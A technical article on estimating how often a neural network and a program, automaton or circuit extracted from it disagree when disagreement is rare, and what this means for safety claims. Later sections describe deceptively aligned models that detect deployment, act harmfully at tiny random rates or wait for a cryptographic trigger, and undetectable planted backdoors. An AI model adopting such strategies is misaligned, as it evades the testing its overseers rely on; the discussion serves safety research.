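# Estimating How Often a Neural Network and a Program Extracted from It Disagree, When Disagreement Is Rare

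## The network, the extracted program and the rate at which they differ

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. The trained network may sort a list or continue a text, but a person cannot see how it does so by looking at the weights. One response is program extraction, in which researchers build a short program, or an automaton, that gives the same answers as the network and that a person can read and reason about. They can then study the program instead of the network.

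Findings about the extracted program apply to the network only on inputs where the two agree. If the extraction is good, a test of ordinary size may find few disagreements or none, but it doesn't show how many remain among the untested inputs. Estimating that number is a problem in rare-event statistics. The approaches range from plain random testing to mathematical proof, and all of them use the same few definitions.

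### Disagreement rate and margin

Write f for the network and g for the program extracted from it. Both take an input x, for instance a string of symbols, and return an answer. Before anyone can say how often the answers differ, they have to say where the inputs come from. The reference distribution D settles this. It is a probability distribution over inputs, such as "pick a length between 1 and 150 at random, then pick each symbol at random". The disagreement rate is the probability that network and program differ on an input from that distribution:

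d = P(f(x) ≠ g(x)), with x drawn from D.

Match accuracy is the share of tested inputs on which the program and the network give the same answer. If the test inputs are independent draws from D, one minus the match accuracy estimates d. Match accuracy differs from task accuracy, which compares answers with the correct ones. A program that sorts every list correctly still disagrees with the network wherever the network sorts incorrectly, and that disagreement is a fault in the program if the aim is to learn about the network.

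Agreement is a yes-or-no matter, but most networks compute something finer on the way to an answer: a score for each possible answer, of which they return the highest. The margin makes use of these scores. It is the network's highest score for any answer other than the program's, minus its score for the program's answer. The two disagree when the margin is above zero. Take a network that chooses between the symbols "a" and "b" and an end marker, and three inputs on which the program's answer is "b":

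| Input | Score for a | Score for b | Score for end | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 2.1 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 − 4.0 = −1.9 | agree |
| second | 2.9 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.9 − 3.0 = −0.1 | agree |
| third | 3.2 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 3.2 − 3.0 = 0.2 | disagree |

Match accuracy counts the first two inputs the same way, although a shift of just over 0.1 in one score would have reversed the outcome on the second. The margin calculation uses the network's scores but only the program's answer, so it also works for an automaton that has no scores.

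### What counts as one disagreement

Whether f(x) ≠ g(x) depends on what counts as an answer. Suppose a network predicts the next symbol at each position of a string, and the program differs from it at one position in 10,000, so d is 10⁻⁴ per symbol. If the answer is instead the whole sequence of predictions for a string of 100 positions, the two disagree when they differ at any position. The rate is then 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁰⁰, or about 1%, if the differences are independent, but it stays at 10⁻⁴ if every string with a difference differs at all 100 positions. In general, the whole-string rate lies between the per-symbol rate and 100 times that rate, depending on how the differences cluster. The margin for a whole string is the largest margin over its positions, which is above zero exactly when at least one position differs.

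Disagreement is harder to define when outputs are sampled. Language models often draw an answer at random instead of returning the one with the highest score, usually with each answer's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. On the first input in the table, this rule gives "b" a probability of 0.82. A sampled answer would therefore differ from the program's "b" about 18% of the time, even though the margin shows comfortable agreement on that input. Two copies of the same network, sampling independently, would differ from each other on about 31% of draws. Because a disagreement rate between sampled outputs can come mostly from sampling randomness, a usable definition compares the top-scoring answers or the probabilities.

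### Decompiling a transformer

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues turned small transformers into short programs in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026). A transformer, the network design behind current language models, processes a string in layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and a small network called an MLP then transforms the result at each position separately. The programs are written in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's. A `select` line scores how strongly each position draws on each earlier one, `aggregate` uses these scores to take a weighted average, an element-wise operation replaces the MLP, and `project` converts the result into scores for the next symbol.

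The method first rewrites the network's computation exactly. The input to the first layer is the sum of a symbol vector and a position vector. An attention score is a product of two such sums, so it expands into four terms: symbol with symbol, symbol with position, position with symbol, and position with position. Each term becomes one `select` line, with a matrix whose rows and columns stand for symbols or positions rather than the network's internal coordinates. Repeating this layer by layer turns the whole network into a program. However, layer normalisation prevents the exact expansion because it divides each vector by its own standard deviation. Huang and colleagues assume that replacing this division with a constant has a negligible effect. They prove that when the assumption holds exactly, the program computes the same input–output map as the network. In that case, d is zero for any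 reference distribution.

The extracted program quickly becomes too long for anyone to read, because its length grows exponentially with the number of layers in the network. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, the program had 56 lines for a one-layer network and 16,201,616 for a four-layer network.

Pruning makes the program readable but can also introduce disagreement with the network. The method attaches a trainable gate to each connection in the network. Closing a gate replaces the signal on that connection with a learned constant. Training balances keeping the output probabilities close to the original network's against keeping few gates open. Pruning goes in rounds, from whole components to paths through them to single attention terms, to avoid writing out millions of lines. Both most-frequent-character networks shrink to equivalent three-line programs that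 count the symbols seen so far, use the counts as scores, and output the symbol with the highest score.

In the last stage, the method tries to replace the remaining learned pieces with simple primitives, such as "attend to positions that hold the same symbol" or "keep only the largest entry". This succeeds for 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLPs. The rest stay as learned matrices and functions, which a person interprets from heat maps, so the extracted program is often partly numerical.

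Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful when match accuracy reaches 90%, a threshold they say they chose "based on common sense". A string counts as a match only if the program and network make the same top prediction at every position where the network received a training signal. For formal languages, the network marks each symbol as permitted or forbidden as the next one, and all these marks must agree at every position. The test inputs are random independent strings of length up to 150, while the networks trained on lengths up to about 50. For most tasks the lengths are spread evenly, so about two thirds of the test strings are longer than anything in training. Because one differing position makes the whole string a mismatch, 90% match accuracy may correspond to a per-symbol disagreement rate far below 10%. If each string has 100 scored positions and each failing string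 fails at just one, the per-symbol disagreement rate is about 0.1%.

On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks at least one network coped with the longer strings, and all eight tasks yielded programs. Among 17 formal languages, networks coped with longer strings on 14, and the method succeeded on nine. It failed on the remaining three tasks and three languages. Average match accuracy over the successful cases was 93% after the first round of pruning and 95% at the end, but individual programs vary a good deal:

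| Task | Match accuracy after pruning | After replacement by primitives |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character, one-layer network | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Most frequent character, four-layer network | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Copying a string without repeated symbols | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Sorting | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Counting from one number to another, first network | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Counting from one number to another, second network | 0.94 | 0.86 |
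| Three interleaved majority votes, two-layer network | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Three interleaved majority votes, four-layer network | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Brackets nested up to depth 4 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Brackets nested up to depth 12 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Two of these programs fall below the 90% threshold after the primitives are inserted, although both were above it before. The acceptance rule allows some loss, since a primitive matrix may stay if match accuracy remains above 95% of its post-pruning value. Huang and colleagues don't report the number of test inputs with these figures. They also round the figures to two decimals, so an entry of 1.00 could mean an observed disagreement rate of anything up to 0.5%.

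Their appendix also shows how much the outcome depends on D. Six networks were almost perfect at the training lengths and poor at the longest ones. None of the six could be matched by a program of this sort when measured on lengths up to 150, but three of the same six could when measured on lengths up to 50, using the same method. Random strings may also leave out the hard cases. One network scored 100% at every tested length on a language that earlier researchers had found difficult for transformers to learn perfectly. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because they had not designed a hard test set for it.

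### Learning an automaton by queries

An older method extracts a finite automaton, which has a fixed list of states. The automaton reads a string symbol by symbol, moves between states by a fixed rule, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in. In 1987 Dana Angluin published L\*, an algorithm that reconstructs an unknown automaton from answers to queries about it. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) applied L\* with a trained recurrent network in place of the unknown automaton. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries a vector of numbers from each step to the next.

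L\* needs two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a given string, which can be done by running the network on it. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton accepts exactly the same strings as the network. If it doesn't, the answer must include a string on which they differ.

Adriaensen and Maene (2024) describe the steps and extend the method to transformers in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*. The algorithm keeps a table whose rows are beginnings of strings and whose columns are endings. Each cell holds the network's answer on the beginning and ending joined together. Beginnings with identical rows count as the same state. The algorithm uses membership queries to fill the table until two conditions hold. Adding any one symbol to a listed beginning must give a row already in the table, and adding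 the same symbol to beginnings with identical rows must give identical rows again. The table then defines an automaton, which the algorithm submits to an equivalence query. If the query returns a counterexample, the algorithm adds it to the table and repeats the process. Otherwise, it stops.

Suppose the network accepts strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s, a language known as parity. It rejects the empty string and accepts "1", so the algorithm creates two states. From three more queries, on "0", "10" and "11", the algorithm concludes that a 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 switches it. After querying five short strings, it has a complete automaton that gives an answer for strings of any length. Only the equivalence query tests whether the network behaves the same way on long strings.

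For two finite automata, that query can be answered exactly, because a parallel walk through both will cover the finitely many pairs of states. A recurrent network's state is a vector of real numbers, so there is no short list of states to check. Trying every string is also impractical, since there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ binary strings of length up to 100. Weiss and colleagues say the exact problem is likely to be intractable. They also note that random sampling may take a long time to find a counterexample when the network and automaton are already similar, which is the simplest form of the rare-disagreement problem.

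Weiss and colleagues use an approximation instead. They divide the network's state space into regions, treat each region as a state of a second automaton, and walk through this automaton and the proposed one in parallel. When the two conflict, running the network shows which is wrong. Either the proposed automaton is wrong and the string that led to the conflict is a counterexample, or the regions are too coarse and one of them has to be split. Every counterexample found this way is real, but Weiss and colleagues state that the two automata can converge while the network still differs from both. For some networks the search also takes a long time and produces automata with more than 30,000 states, so they set a limit on time or size and keep the last proposed automaton.

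When an extraction algorithm stops because it finds no more counterexamples, that is weak evidence that the extracted machine agrees with the network on long strings. Adriaensen and Maene tested extracted machines on the last ten positions of 1,000 strings of length 100. For strings made up only of 1s, the machines matched the transformers perfectly. On parity, the transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average. Two of the three parity extractions stopped within a quarter of a second, having found no more counterexamples, but the extracted machines matched the transformers' predictions on the last ten positions only 49.6% of the time, averaged over the three runs.

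Other researchers replace the equivalence query with random sampling. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extracts automata that can store numbers from a sequence and compare later numbers with them. It uses the network only to label inputs, and tests each candidate automaton on fresh random samples. An accepted automaton has a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ, the disagreement rate is at most ε. Hong and colleagues call this guarantee statistical rather than absolute, and it holds only under the chosen reference distribution.

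*Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026), which extracts grammars for nested brackets, shows how much can lie outside that distribution. An earlier algorithm of this type records every string with unbalanced brackets as rejected without running the network on it, but da Silva and Yovine ran the network on those strings too. For one transformer trained on balanced brackets, including the network's outputs on them increased the size of the automaton from 2 states to 53. The grammars from the two methods still agreed on every well-formed case among 2,000 random samples. The transformer was accepting strings that no grammar of this kind can generate, which a match accuracy computed only over balanced strings cannot detect.

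### What 99.9% leaves open

Even with D and the event fixed, very different programs can have high match accuracy. Suppose one extracted program disagrees with its network on one input in a thousand, and all of those inputs are harmless. Its disagreement rate is 0.001 and its match accuracy is about 99.9%. A second program disagrees on the same inputs and on one further input in a billion, where the network does something dangerous that the program does not. Its disagreement rate is 0.001000001. A test of a million inputs would contain 0.001 dangerous ones on average, so about 999 in 1,000 such tests would contain none and would give the two programs identical scores. The problem is to determine which program one has when testing billions of inputs is infeasible.

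## Why rare disagreements decide what a safety claim is worth

An extracted program can support a simple safety argument: the program does nothing dangerous, and the network behaves like the program, so the network is safe. The second premise fails whenever the two disagree, and a short probability calculation shows how much a given disagreement rate weakens the conclusion.

### The safety inequality

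Suppose that for every input there is a list of harmful answers, so that whether the network does harm depends only on the input and its answer. Draw an input x from the reference distribution. If the network's answer is harmful, the program either gives the same answer, which makes the program harmful on x too, or gives a different one. The probabilities of these two cases add up:

P(f harmful) = P(f harmful and f = g) + P(f harmful and f ≠ g)

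Wherever f is harmful and f = g, g is harmful as well, so the first term on the right is at most P(g harmful). Therefore

P(f harmful) ≤ P(g harmful) + P(f harmful and f ≠ g).

The last term cannot exceed d, which gives the cruder bound P(f harmful) ≤ P(g harmful) + d.

If inspection shows that the program is harmless on every input, P(g harmful) is zero. The network's probability of harm is then P(f harmful and f ≠ g), which further study of the program cannot reduce. A complete inspection is realistic for the three-line counting programs that Huang and colleagues extracted. It is harder for their programs that keep learned matrices, and any doubt about those must be included in the inequality as P(g harmful). Even then, d can easily account for most of the cruder bound, which is 1.001 × 10⁻⁶ when P(g harmful) is 10⁻⁹ and d is 10⁻⁶.

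### A billion queries

At d = 10⁻⁶, match accuracy is 99.9999%. If the network answers a billion queries from the same distribution, the expected number of disagreements is 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 1,000. The table compares this deployment with a test of one million inputs.

| Disagreement rate | Expected disagreements in the test | Chance that the test finds none | Expected disagreements in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
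| 10⁻⁴ | 100 | practically 0 | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 | 99% | 10 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0001 | 99.99% | 0.1 |

At a rate of 10⁻⁸, the test will almost certainly find nothing, yet the chance of at least one disagreement in deployment is about 99.995%. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, argue that one reason to care about behaviour that never appears in training is that some AI systems will process far more inputs in use, and some behaviour is unacceptable even once. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) adds that a malign system could exploit this difference in volume even if it can't tell tests from real use. It could act harmfully at random, with a fixed probability low enough to escape notice in training but high enough to succeed eventually.

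A fair objection is that most of those 1,000 disagreements will be trivial. For example, a network that misplaces one item in a long list disagrees with a sorting program but endangers nobody. Suppose one disagreement in 10,000 is harmful. The billion queries then contain 0.1 harmful answers on average, and a bound based on d overstates the danger by a factor of 10,000. The obvious response is to estimate P(f harmful and f ≠ g) directly instead of using d in its place.

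That gives a tighter bound, but the event is much rarer. In the example its probability is 10⁻¹⁰, so random testing needs ten billion inputs on average to produce one case, compared with a million for a disagreement of any kind. Measuring the harmful share on a few disagreements and multiplying it by d is unsafe. If 1% of disagreements are harmful, a random sample of 100 disagreements will contain none that are harmful 37% of the time.

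The narrower event also requires a definition of harm that a computer can apply to billions of answers. The Alignment Research Center calls such a test a catastrophe detector and suggests using a weaker, trusted AI model to examine what the stronger one proposes. The weaker model could have more time and could question the stronger one about its plan, but it may still have no chance of recognising some catastrophic actions, and it may flag some harmless ones by mistake. The rate of the narrower event is therefore more relevant but depends on an imperfect detector. Counting all disagreements requires no detector, because the program's answer serves as the standard, but the resulting rate includes many trivial cases.

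### What simplification leaves out

Extraction methods tend to keep common behaviour better than rare behaviour, so a sample of ordinary disagreements may not be a fair guide to the rest. For example, the pruning method from the previous section trades off closeness to the original network against the number of connections it keeps. Suppose one connection matters on only one input in a million, and removing it raises the loss on that input by 10. The average loss then rises by 0.00001. If the pruning objective's penalty for keeping the connection is larger than that, training removes it. The calculation is the same whether the connection handles an odd bracket pattern or produces a dangerous reply to a rare phrase.

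Engineers face a similar trade-off when they compress a network by removing weights or storing them with fewer bits (quantization), because they want the smaller network to behave like the original. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) found that image classifiers can be heavily compressed with almost no loss of overall accuracy, but that the compressed networks do worse on infrequent cases. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) explains why standard datasets contain few inputs on which the two networks differ. If the training and test sets contained many such inputs, developers would notice the drop in accuracy and repair the compressed network before release. Its method therefore searches for such inputs outside those sets.

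Accuracy can also stay the same while answers change, since a compressed network may lose some correct answers and gain others. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) credits Dutta and colleagues with naming such changes "flips" in compressed language models. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Nikolić and colleagues that a standard measure of distance between the original and compressed models' outputs tracks how much they disagree, but not in which direction. A small average distance therefore doesn't show whether the changed answers are the dangerous ones.

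Even careful compression leaves disagreement rates far above one in a million. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, with a compressed version meant to preserve its output distribution. The researchers generated responses with the original model and fed the same text to the compressed one. At 124 of 6,531 positions, or 1.9%, the compressed model's top-ranked token (a word or piece of a word) was different.

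With harsher compression, the damage a test detects can depend on what it measures. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether heavily quantized small models could still use rare words in a text and define them. Some could use the words but no longer define them, so a test of usage alone would have missed the damage. Others lost both abilities, including Qwen2.5-3B, whose scores fell from about 0.9 to zero.

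### Circuits that miss the network's mistakes

Circuits are closer to extracted programs, since people study both to learn about the whole network. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers believe performs one task. To test it, they keep those components running and replace the outputs of all the others, for instance with averages or with outputs from a different input.

Researchers had mostly judged circuits by average performance. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the worst cases of three published circuits. For each circuit, they paired each of 1,000 task inputs with each of 1,000 inputs that supplied the replacement outputs, giving a million pairs. They then measured the KL divergence between the network's output and the circuit's, which is zero when the two probability distributions are identical and grows as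 they differ.

| Task | Mean divergence | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient of a gift | 5.15 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
| Name the next argument in a function's documentation | 3.91 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| Complete a year with a later one | 2.09 | 4.63 | 5.31 |

On the gift task, where the network completes sentences such as "John gave a necklace to", the worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary contexts and become active when a romantic object appears. On the documentation task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared the same replacement input. The year circuit did much better, and its top answer matched the network's in all ten of its worst cases. However, the mean divergences were already large, partly because this test mixed inputs more freely than the original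 evaluations had. The experiment is therefore better evidence that failures cluster on particular inputs than that a circuit can have excellent average agreement and still fail in rare cases.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence for that second point in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. They used the gift task with GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, and scored each circuit by whether it chose the same name as the network. The network chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. A circuit that earlier researchers had built by hand agreed with the network on 99.5% of the prompts the network got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Since there were only two possible names, the circuit gave the correct answer on 84.8% of the network's errors. Someone relying on the circuit would therefore have overestimated how often the network was right.

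Weighting those two percentages by how often each kind of prompt occurs gives an overall match accuracy of about 98.8%. About 60% of the disagreements fall on the 0.9% of prompts where the network errs. Circuits from three automated methods had the same weakness. When averages replaced the missing outputs, these circuits and the hand-built one each reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the network's errors.

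Zhang and colleagues added 63 combinations of attention head and position to the hand-built circuit and tested it on 26,000 fresh prompts, of which the network got 225 wrong. The share of these errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14% to 75%. Agreement on the other prompts fell from 99.34% to 98.93%, so overall match accuracy rose only from about 98.6% to 98.7%. Match accuracy alone would hardly distinguish a circuit that misses most of the network's errors from one that reproduces three quarters of them.

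The missing computations again involved the object in the sentence. The larger circuit newly reproduced the errors on 137 prompts. On 107 of these, giving the added heads information about a snack instead of the real object restored the correct name. Zhang and colleagues don't identify which feature of the object matters, so this result is consistent with the earlier one on romantic objects but doesn't confirm it.

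Rarity does not fully explain why circuits reproduce a network's errors less often than its correct answers. On a science quiz, 38% of the examples that Zhang and colleagues used to find a circuit were errors by the network, Gemma-2. A circuit with 1% of the network's connections still reproduced 80.3% of its correct choices but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Some of the gap arises because networks often err when their top two scores are close, and a small change can then switch the answer. When the researchers compared correct and wrong answers whose top two scores were equally far apart, the gap shrank or disappeared in several quiz settings but persisted in every circuit for the gift task. On that task, giving errors half the total weight during circuit discovery raised the share of errors reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

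A circuit may also match the network on every sampled input but differ from it on nearby ones. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) built circuits for image networks by checking sampled inputs, then tested whether the circuit's scores stayed within a permitted distance of the network's for all slightly altered images in a neighbourhood around those inputs. They did in 46.5% of cases on one dataset and 9.5% on another. These results don't translate into a disagreement rate, because a single altered image is enough to fail the test, and the test compares scores rather than final answers.

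### Counterexamples that random tests missed

The compression and circuit studies compare networks with smaller networks, but Weiss and colleagues had already found hidden disagreements between networks and automata in 2018. They trained two recurrent networks to recognise strings of letters and brackets in which the brackets balance. Both networks classified about 44,600 training strings without error, with brackets nested up to 11 deep. The researchers then ran the L\* algorithm on each network twice, for up to 400 seconds. One run looked for counterexamples by searching through the network's internal states, and the other by trying up to 1,000 random strings of each length.

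| Network | Search for counterexamples | Automaton agrees with network on training strings | Deepest nesting the automaton handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Guided by internal states | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | Random strings | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | Guided by internal states | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | Random strings | 94.19% | 3 |

Each automaton that L\* produced handled brackets nested up to some depth, and each counterexample led to an automaton that handled one more level. On the GRU, a standard design of recurrent network, the random search found only two counterexamples, the second after 32.6 seconds. The guided search found ten, none of which took more than 11 seconds. One was a string with unbalanced brackets that the network accepted despite its perfect training score.

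Random strings almost never reach the deep nesting on which a shallow automaton and the network differ. The alphabet has 28 symbols, so the probability that a random string of length 18 consists of nine opening brackets followed by nine closing ones is 28⁻¹⁸, or about 10⁻²⁶. The training strings did reach deep nesting, because the researchers generated them with a function that produces balanced brackets.

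The other experiment used a network that recognises simple email addresses. It scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but the guided search found seven counterexamples to the proposed automata, each within about eight seconds. The network wrongly accepted three of them, `25.net`, `5x.nem` and `2hs.net`, which contain no @ sign. In 400 seconds, random sampling found no counterexample beyond one that the researchers had supplied at the start. After seeing the perfect test score, a person might propose the intended rule for email addresses as a readable program for the network, but that rule disagrees with the network on these three strings. The rule the network had actually learned was too complicated to extract in the available time. The best automaton had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance.

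Neither experiment measures how common such strings are, because the search targeted them directly. The detector that da Silva and Yovine built for grammars of nested brackets doesn't measure this either. It monitors the grammar-learning algorithm, runs the network once on each unbalanced string that comes up, and records those the network accepts.

On 15 artificial targets that such grammars describe exactly, the detector checked 24,228 unbalanced strings and found none that were accepted. The bracket transformer from the previous section accepted 33 of the 78 strings the detector checked. When da Silva and Yovine let the algorithm learn from these answers, it examined 12,001 unbalanced strings, and the transformer accepted 9,535. Of the accepted strings, 4,464 had too many closing brackets and 5,071 had too many opening ones.

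The share of accepted strings was 42% in one run and 79% in the other, for the same transformer. The share depends on which strings the algorithm queries, so it does not estimate a disagreement rate under any fixed distribution. Da Silva and Yovine make this point, and add that an estimate would need a separate sampler that draws unbalanced strings independently of the algorithm.

### When deployment inputs differ from test inputs

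The disagreement rate in deployment depends on how the distribution of real inputs differs from D.

Write p(x) for the probability of input x under D and p′(x) for its probability in deployment. The deployment disagreement rate d′ is the sum of p′(x) over all inputs on which network and program differ. As long as p(x) is above zero, p′(x) equals p(x) multiplied by the density ratio p′(x)/p(x). If R is the largest value of this ratio over all inputs, then

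d′ = Σ [p′(x)/p(x)] · p(x) ≤ R · Σ p(x) = R · d,

where both sums run over the inputs on which the two differ. Take the test distribution of Huang and colleagues, which for most tasks spreads lengths evenly from 1 to 150. If users send only strings of length 101 to 150, again spread evenly, each of these lengths becomes three times as likely. R is 3, so a disagreement rate of 10⁻⁶ in testing can become at most 3 × 10⁻⁶.

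Larger shifts can make the bound useless, because the probability ratios at each position in a string multiply. If the symbol at each of 20 independent positions is twice as likely in deployment as in testing, the ratio for the whole string is 2²⁰, or about a million. At d = 10⁻⁶ the bound is then about 1, which is true of any probability.

The bound describes the worst case, in which the shift makes every disagreement as much more likely as possible. The exact value of d′ is d times the average density ratio over the inputs where the network and program disagree, so a shift towards other inputs can lower the rate. An attacker, however, will aim for the worst case. Suppose D is uniform over binary strings of length 30 and the network and program differ on only one of them. Then d is 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion. An attacker who knows that string can send it every time, which makes R equal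 to 2³⁰ and d′ equal to 1.

For inputs that D never produces, p(x) is zero and the ratio is infinite. Suppose D produces only strings up to length 150, and the program matches the network on all of them but differs on every longer string. Then d is zero and no number of tests from D would reveal the problem, but in a deployment with only longer strings d′ is 1.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured how closely simplified transformers match the originals under such shifts. They trained transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep, and then simplified the second attention layer. In one version, they reduced the vectors that determine where attention goes to as few as four dimensions. The simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns that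 had appeared in training. Their predictions diverged considerably on new patterns, even though the original remained almost perfect.

Another version put all attention on the highest-scoring position, similar to the "keep only the largest entry" primitive of Huang and colleagues. This version stayed faithful to the original network on new patterns but not on strings nested more deeply than in training. On those deeper strings, the original was right about 75% of the time, and the simplified network did slightly better. A researcher who studied only the simplified networks would therefore have underestimated the original in one case and overestimated it in the other. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks they trained to predict the next character in Java code and tested on other programming languages.

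### Choosing a deliberately wide distribution

Wu and Hilton propose solving this problem by choosing D so that it gives some probability, however small, to every input that might occur in deployment. The density ratio is then finite everywhere. A test could never sample such a distribution thoroughly, so the idea depends on methods that can estimate very small probabilities.

One way to widen D, which the Alignment Research Center discusses, is to add noise to ordinary inputs. At the extreme, D becomes uniform over all possible inputs, so it includes any dangerous ones. If instead 99% of the new distribution comes from the old D and 1% from the uniform distribution, the density ratio on ordinary inputs rises by no more than about 1%. But for inputs that the old D never produced, the ratio is finite but enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, any particular text of 100 tokens has a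 probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ under the uniform distribution, so a useful bound for a deployment that favours this text would require an estimate of d on a similar scale.

Wide distributions also contain mostly gibberish. If the program and the network differ on half of all random token strings, the 1% of uniform inputs alone brings the disagreement rate to 0.5%, and any important disagreement is hard to find among the meaningless ones. Here the narrower event "differs and is harmful" has an advantage over d. Wu and Hilton note that catastrophe would have to be defined so strictly that a model could not trigger it by accident.

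The Alignment Research Center also suggests a more realistic way to vary the inputs, using a red team of people who search for inputs that make a system misbehave. The team might use another AI model to alter ordinary prompts or write new ones. If this process is random, it defines a distribution over inputs. The chance of finding a dangerous input may be one in a billion per attempt, too small for the team to expect to find one, but a method that can estimate that chance without finding such an input could still detect the danger.

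### Networks that detect deployment

Wu and Hilton's hardest case is deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is in training or deployment and behaves well only in training. An extracted program could easily miss this behavior. If all the inputs used for the extraction look like tests, the part of the network that responds to signs of deployment has no visible effect, so pruning can remove it. The program then looks harmless, and its match accuracy on test-like inputs is near 100%.

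A wide D might still expose such a model, because the model will sometimes misclassify a test input as a real one. Suppose it does so, and acts harmfully, on one test input in a billion. In deployment, where the clues are genuine, it might find an opportunity to act harmfully on one query in a thousand. Random testing would very probably not distinguish it from a benign model, but an accurate estimate of the tail probability would. The Alignment Research Center argues that even a rough estimate could be enough, because catastrophic actions are complex and a benign model is very unlikely to take one by accident. A deceptive model's rate should therefore be far higher, even if it is still tiny.

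This argument fails if the model causes harm only on an input that the testers cannot produce. A model might predict that someone will eventually solve a certain cryptographic puzzle, and act harmfully only when the solution appears in its input. The testers don't have the solution, so a realistic D that they construct may give it zero probability. A uniform distribution would include it, but with a probability so small that the model's harmful rate might be indistinguishable from zero. The Alignment Research Center's stated goal is to build estimates that use all the information the model has about its future inputs, but it doesn't give a method that achieves this.

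### Triggers that testing cannot find

An attacker can create the same difficulty by planting a trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, this is possible for any classifier. Their construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier behaves like the original unless the input carries a valid signature. A tester who can run both classifiers but lacks the key cannot feasibly find even one input on which they differ. The disagreement rate is therefore negligible under every distribution that such a tester could feasibly sample.

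That result covers testers who only run the classifier. People extracting a program can often read the weights too, and a signature check might be visible there. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for two simpler kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer, no efficient algorithm can tell a network with a planted trigger from a clean one, even given a complete description of the weights and the training data.

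*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends undetectable backdoors to a class of deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The attacker changes only how that matrix is drawn. Honest and altered networks then have almost the same distribution of weights, so even a test with unlimited computing power can barely do better than guessing whether a network was altered. The planted secret lets its holder change any input substantially while leaving the network's output almost the same, which could make a dangerous input look like a harmless one. It does not let the holder choose an arbitrary output. Honestly trained networks of this class also contain such pairs of inputs, but under the paper's cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently.

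These proofs rule out a general method that inspects any network and certifies in reasonable time that it has no hidden trigger. None of them shows that ordinary training produces such triggers, and none fully covers current language models. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) identifies some of the conditions under which defense is possible against attackers whose method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. With limited computing power, defending against these attackers is easier than learning the function from examples, but it becomes impossible once the class of functions is rich enough to hide how a program works.

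A signature trigger is also an extreme case of the density-ratio problem. For a classifier with such a trigger, an estimate of d near zero would be correct for every distribution the tester can sample, but the person with the key can still produce a disagreement on every query.

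## What random sampling can and cannot bound

The most direct way to estimate a disagreement rate is to draw inputs independently from the reference distribution, run both the network and the program on each, and count the inputs on which their outputs differ. The count gives an upper confidence bound, a value calculated so that, over repeated sampling, it lies above the true rate with a stated probability. This method works for any network and program and requires no access to the weights. Its drawback is that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to one over the rate.

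### When no disagreement appears

If the true rate is d, one random input shows agreement with probability 1 − d, and n independent inputs all show agreement with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of d at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − d)ⁿ = 0.05, so d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It holds because ln(1 − d) is close to −d when d is small, and ln 0.05 is −2.996. After 3,000 agreements in a row, the bound is 0.1%, and after three million it is one in a million.

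Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra samples. Moving from 95% to 99.9% confidence changes the 3 in the bound 3/n to 6.9, and moving to 99.9999% changes it to 13.8. Making the bound ten times lower takes ten times as many samples at any confidence level.

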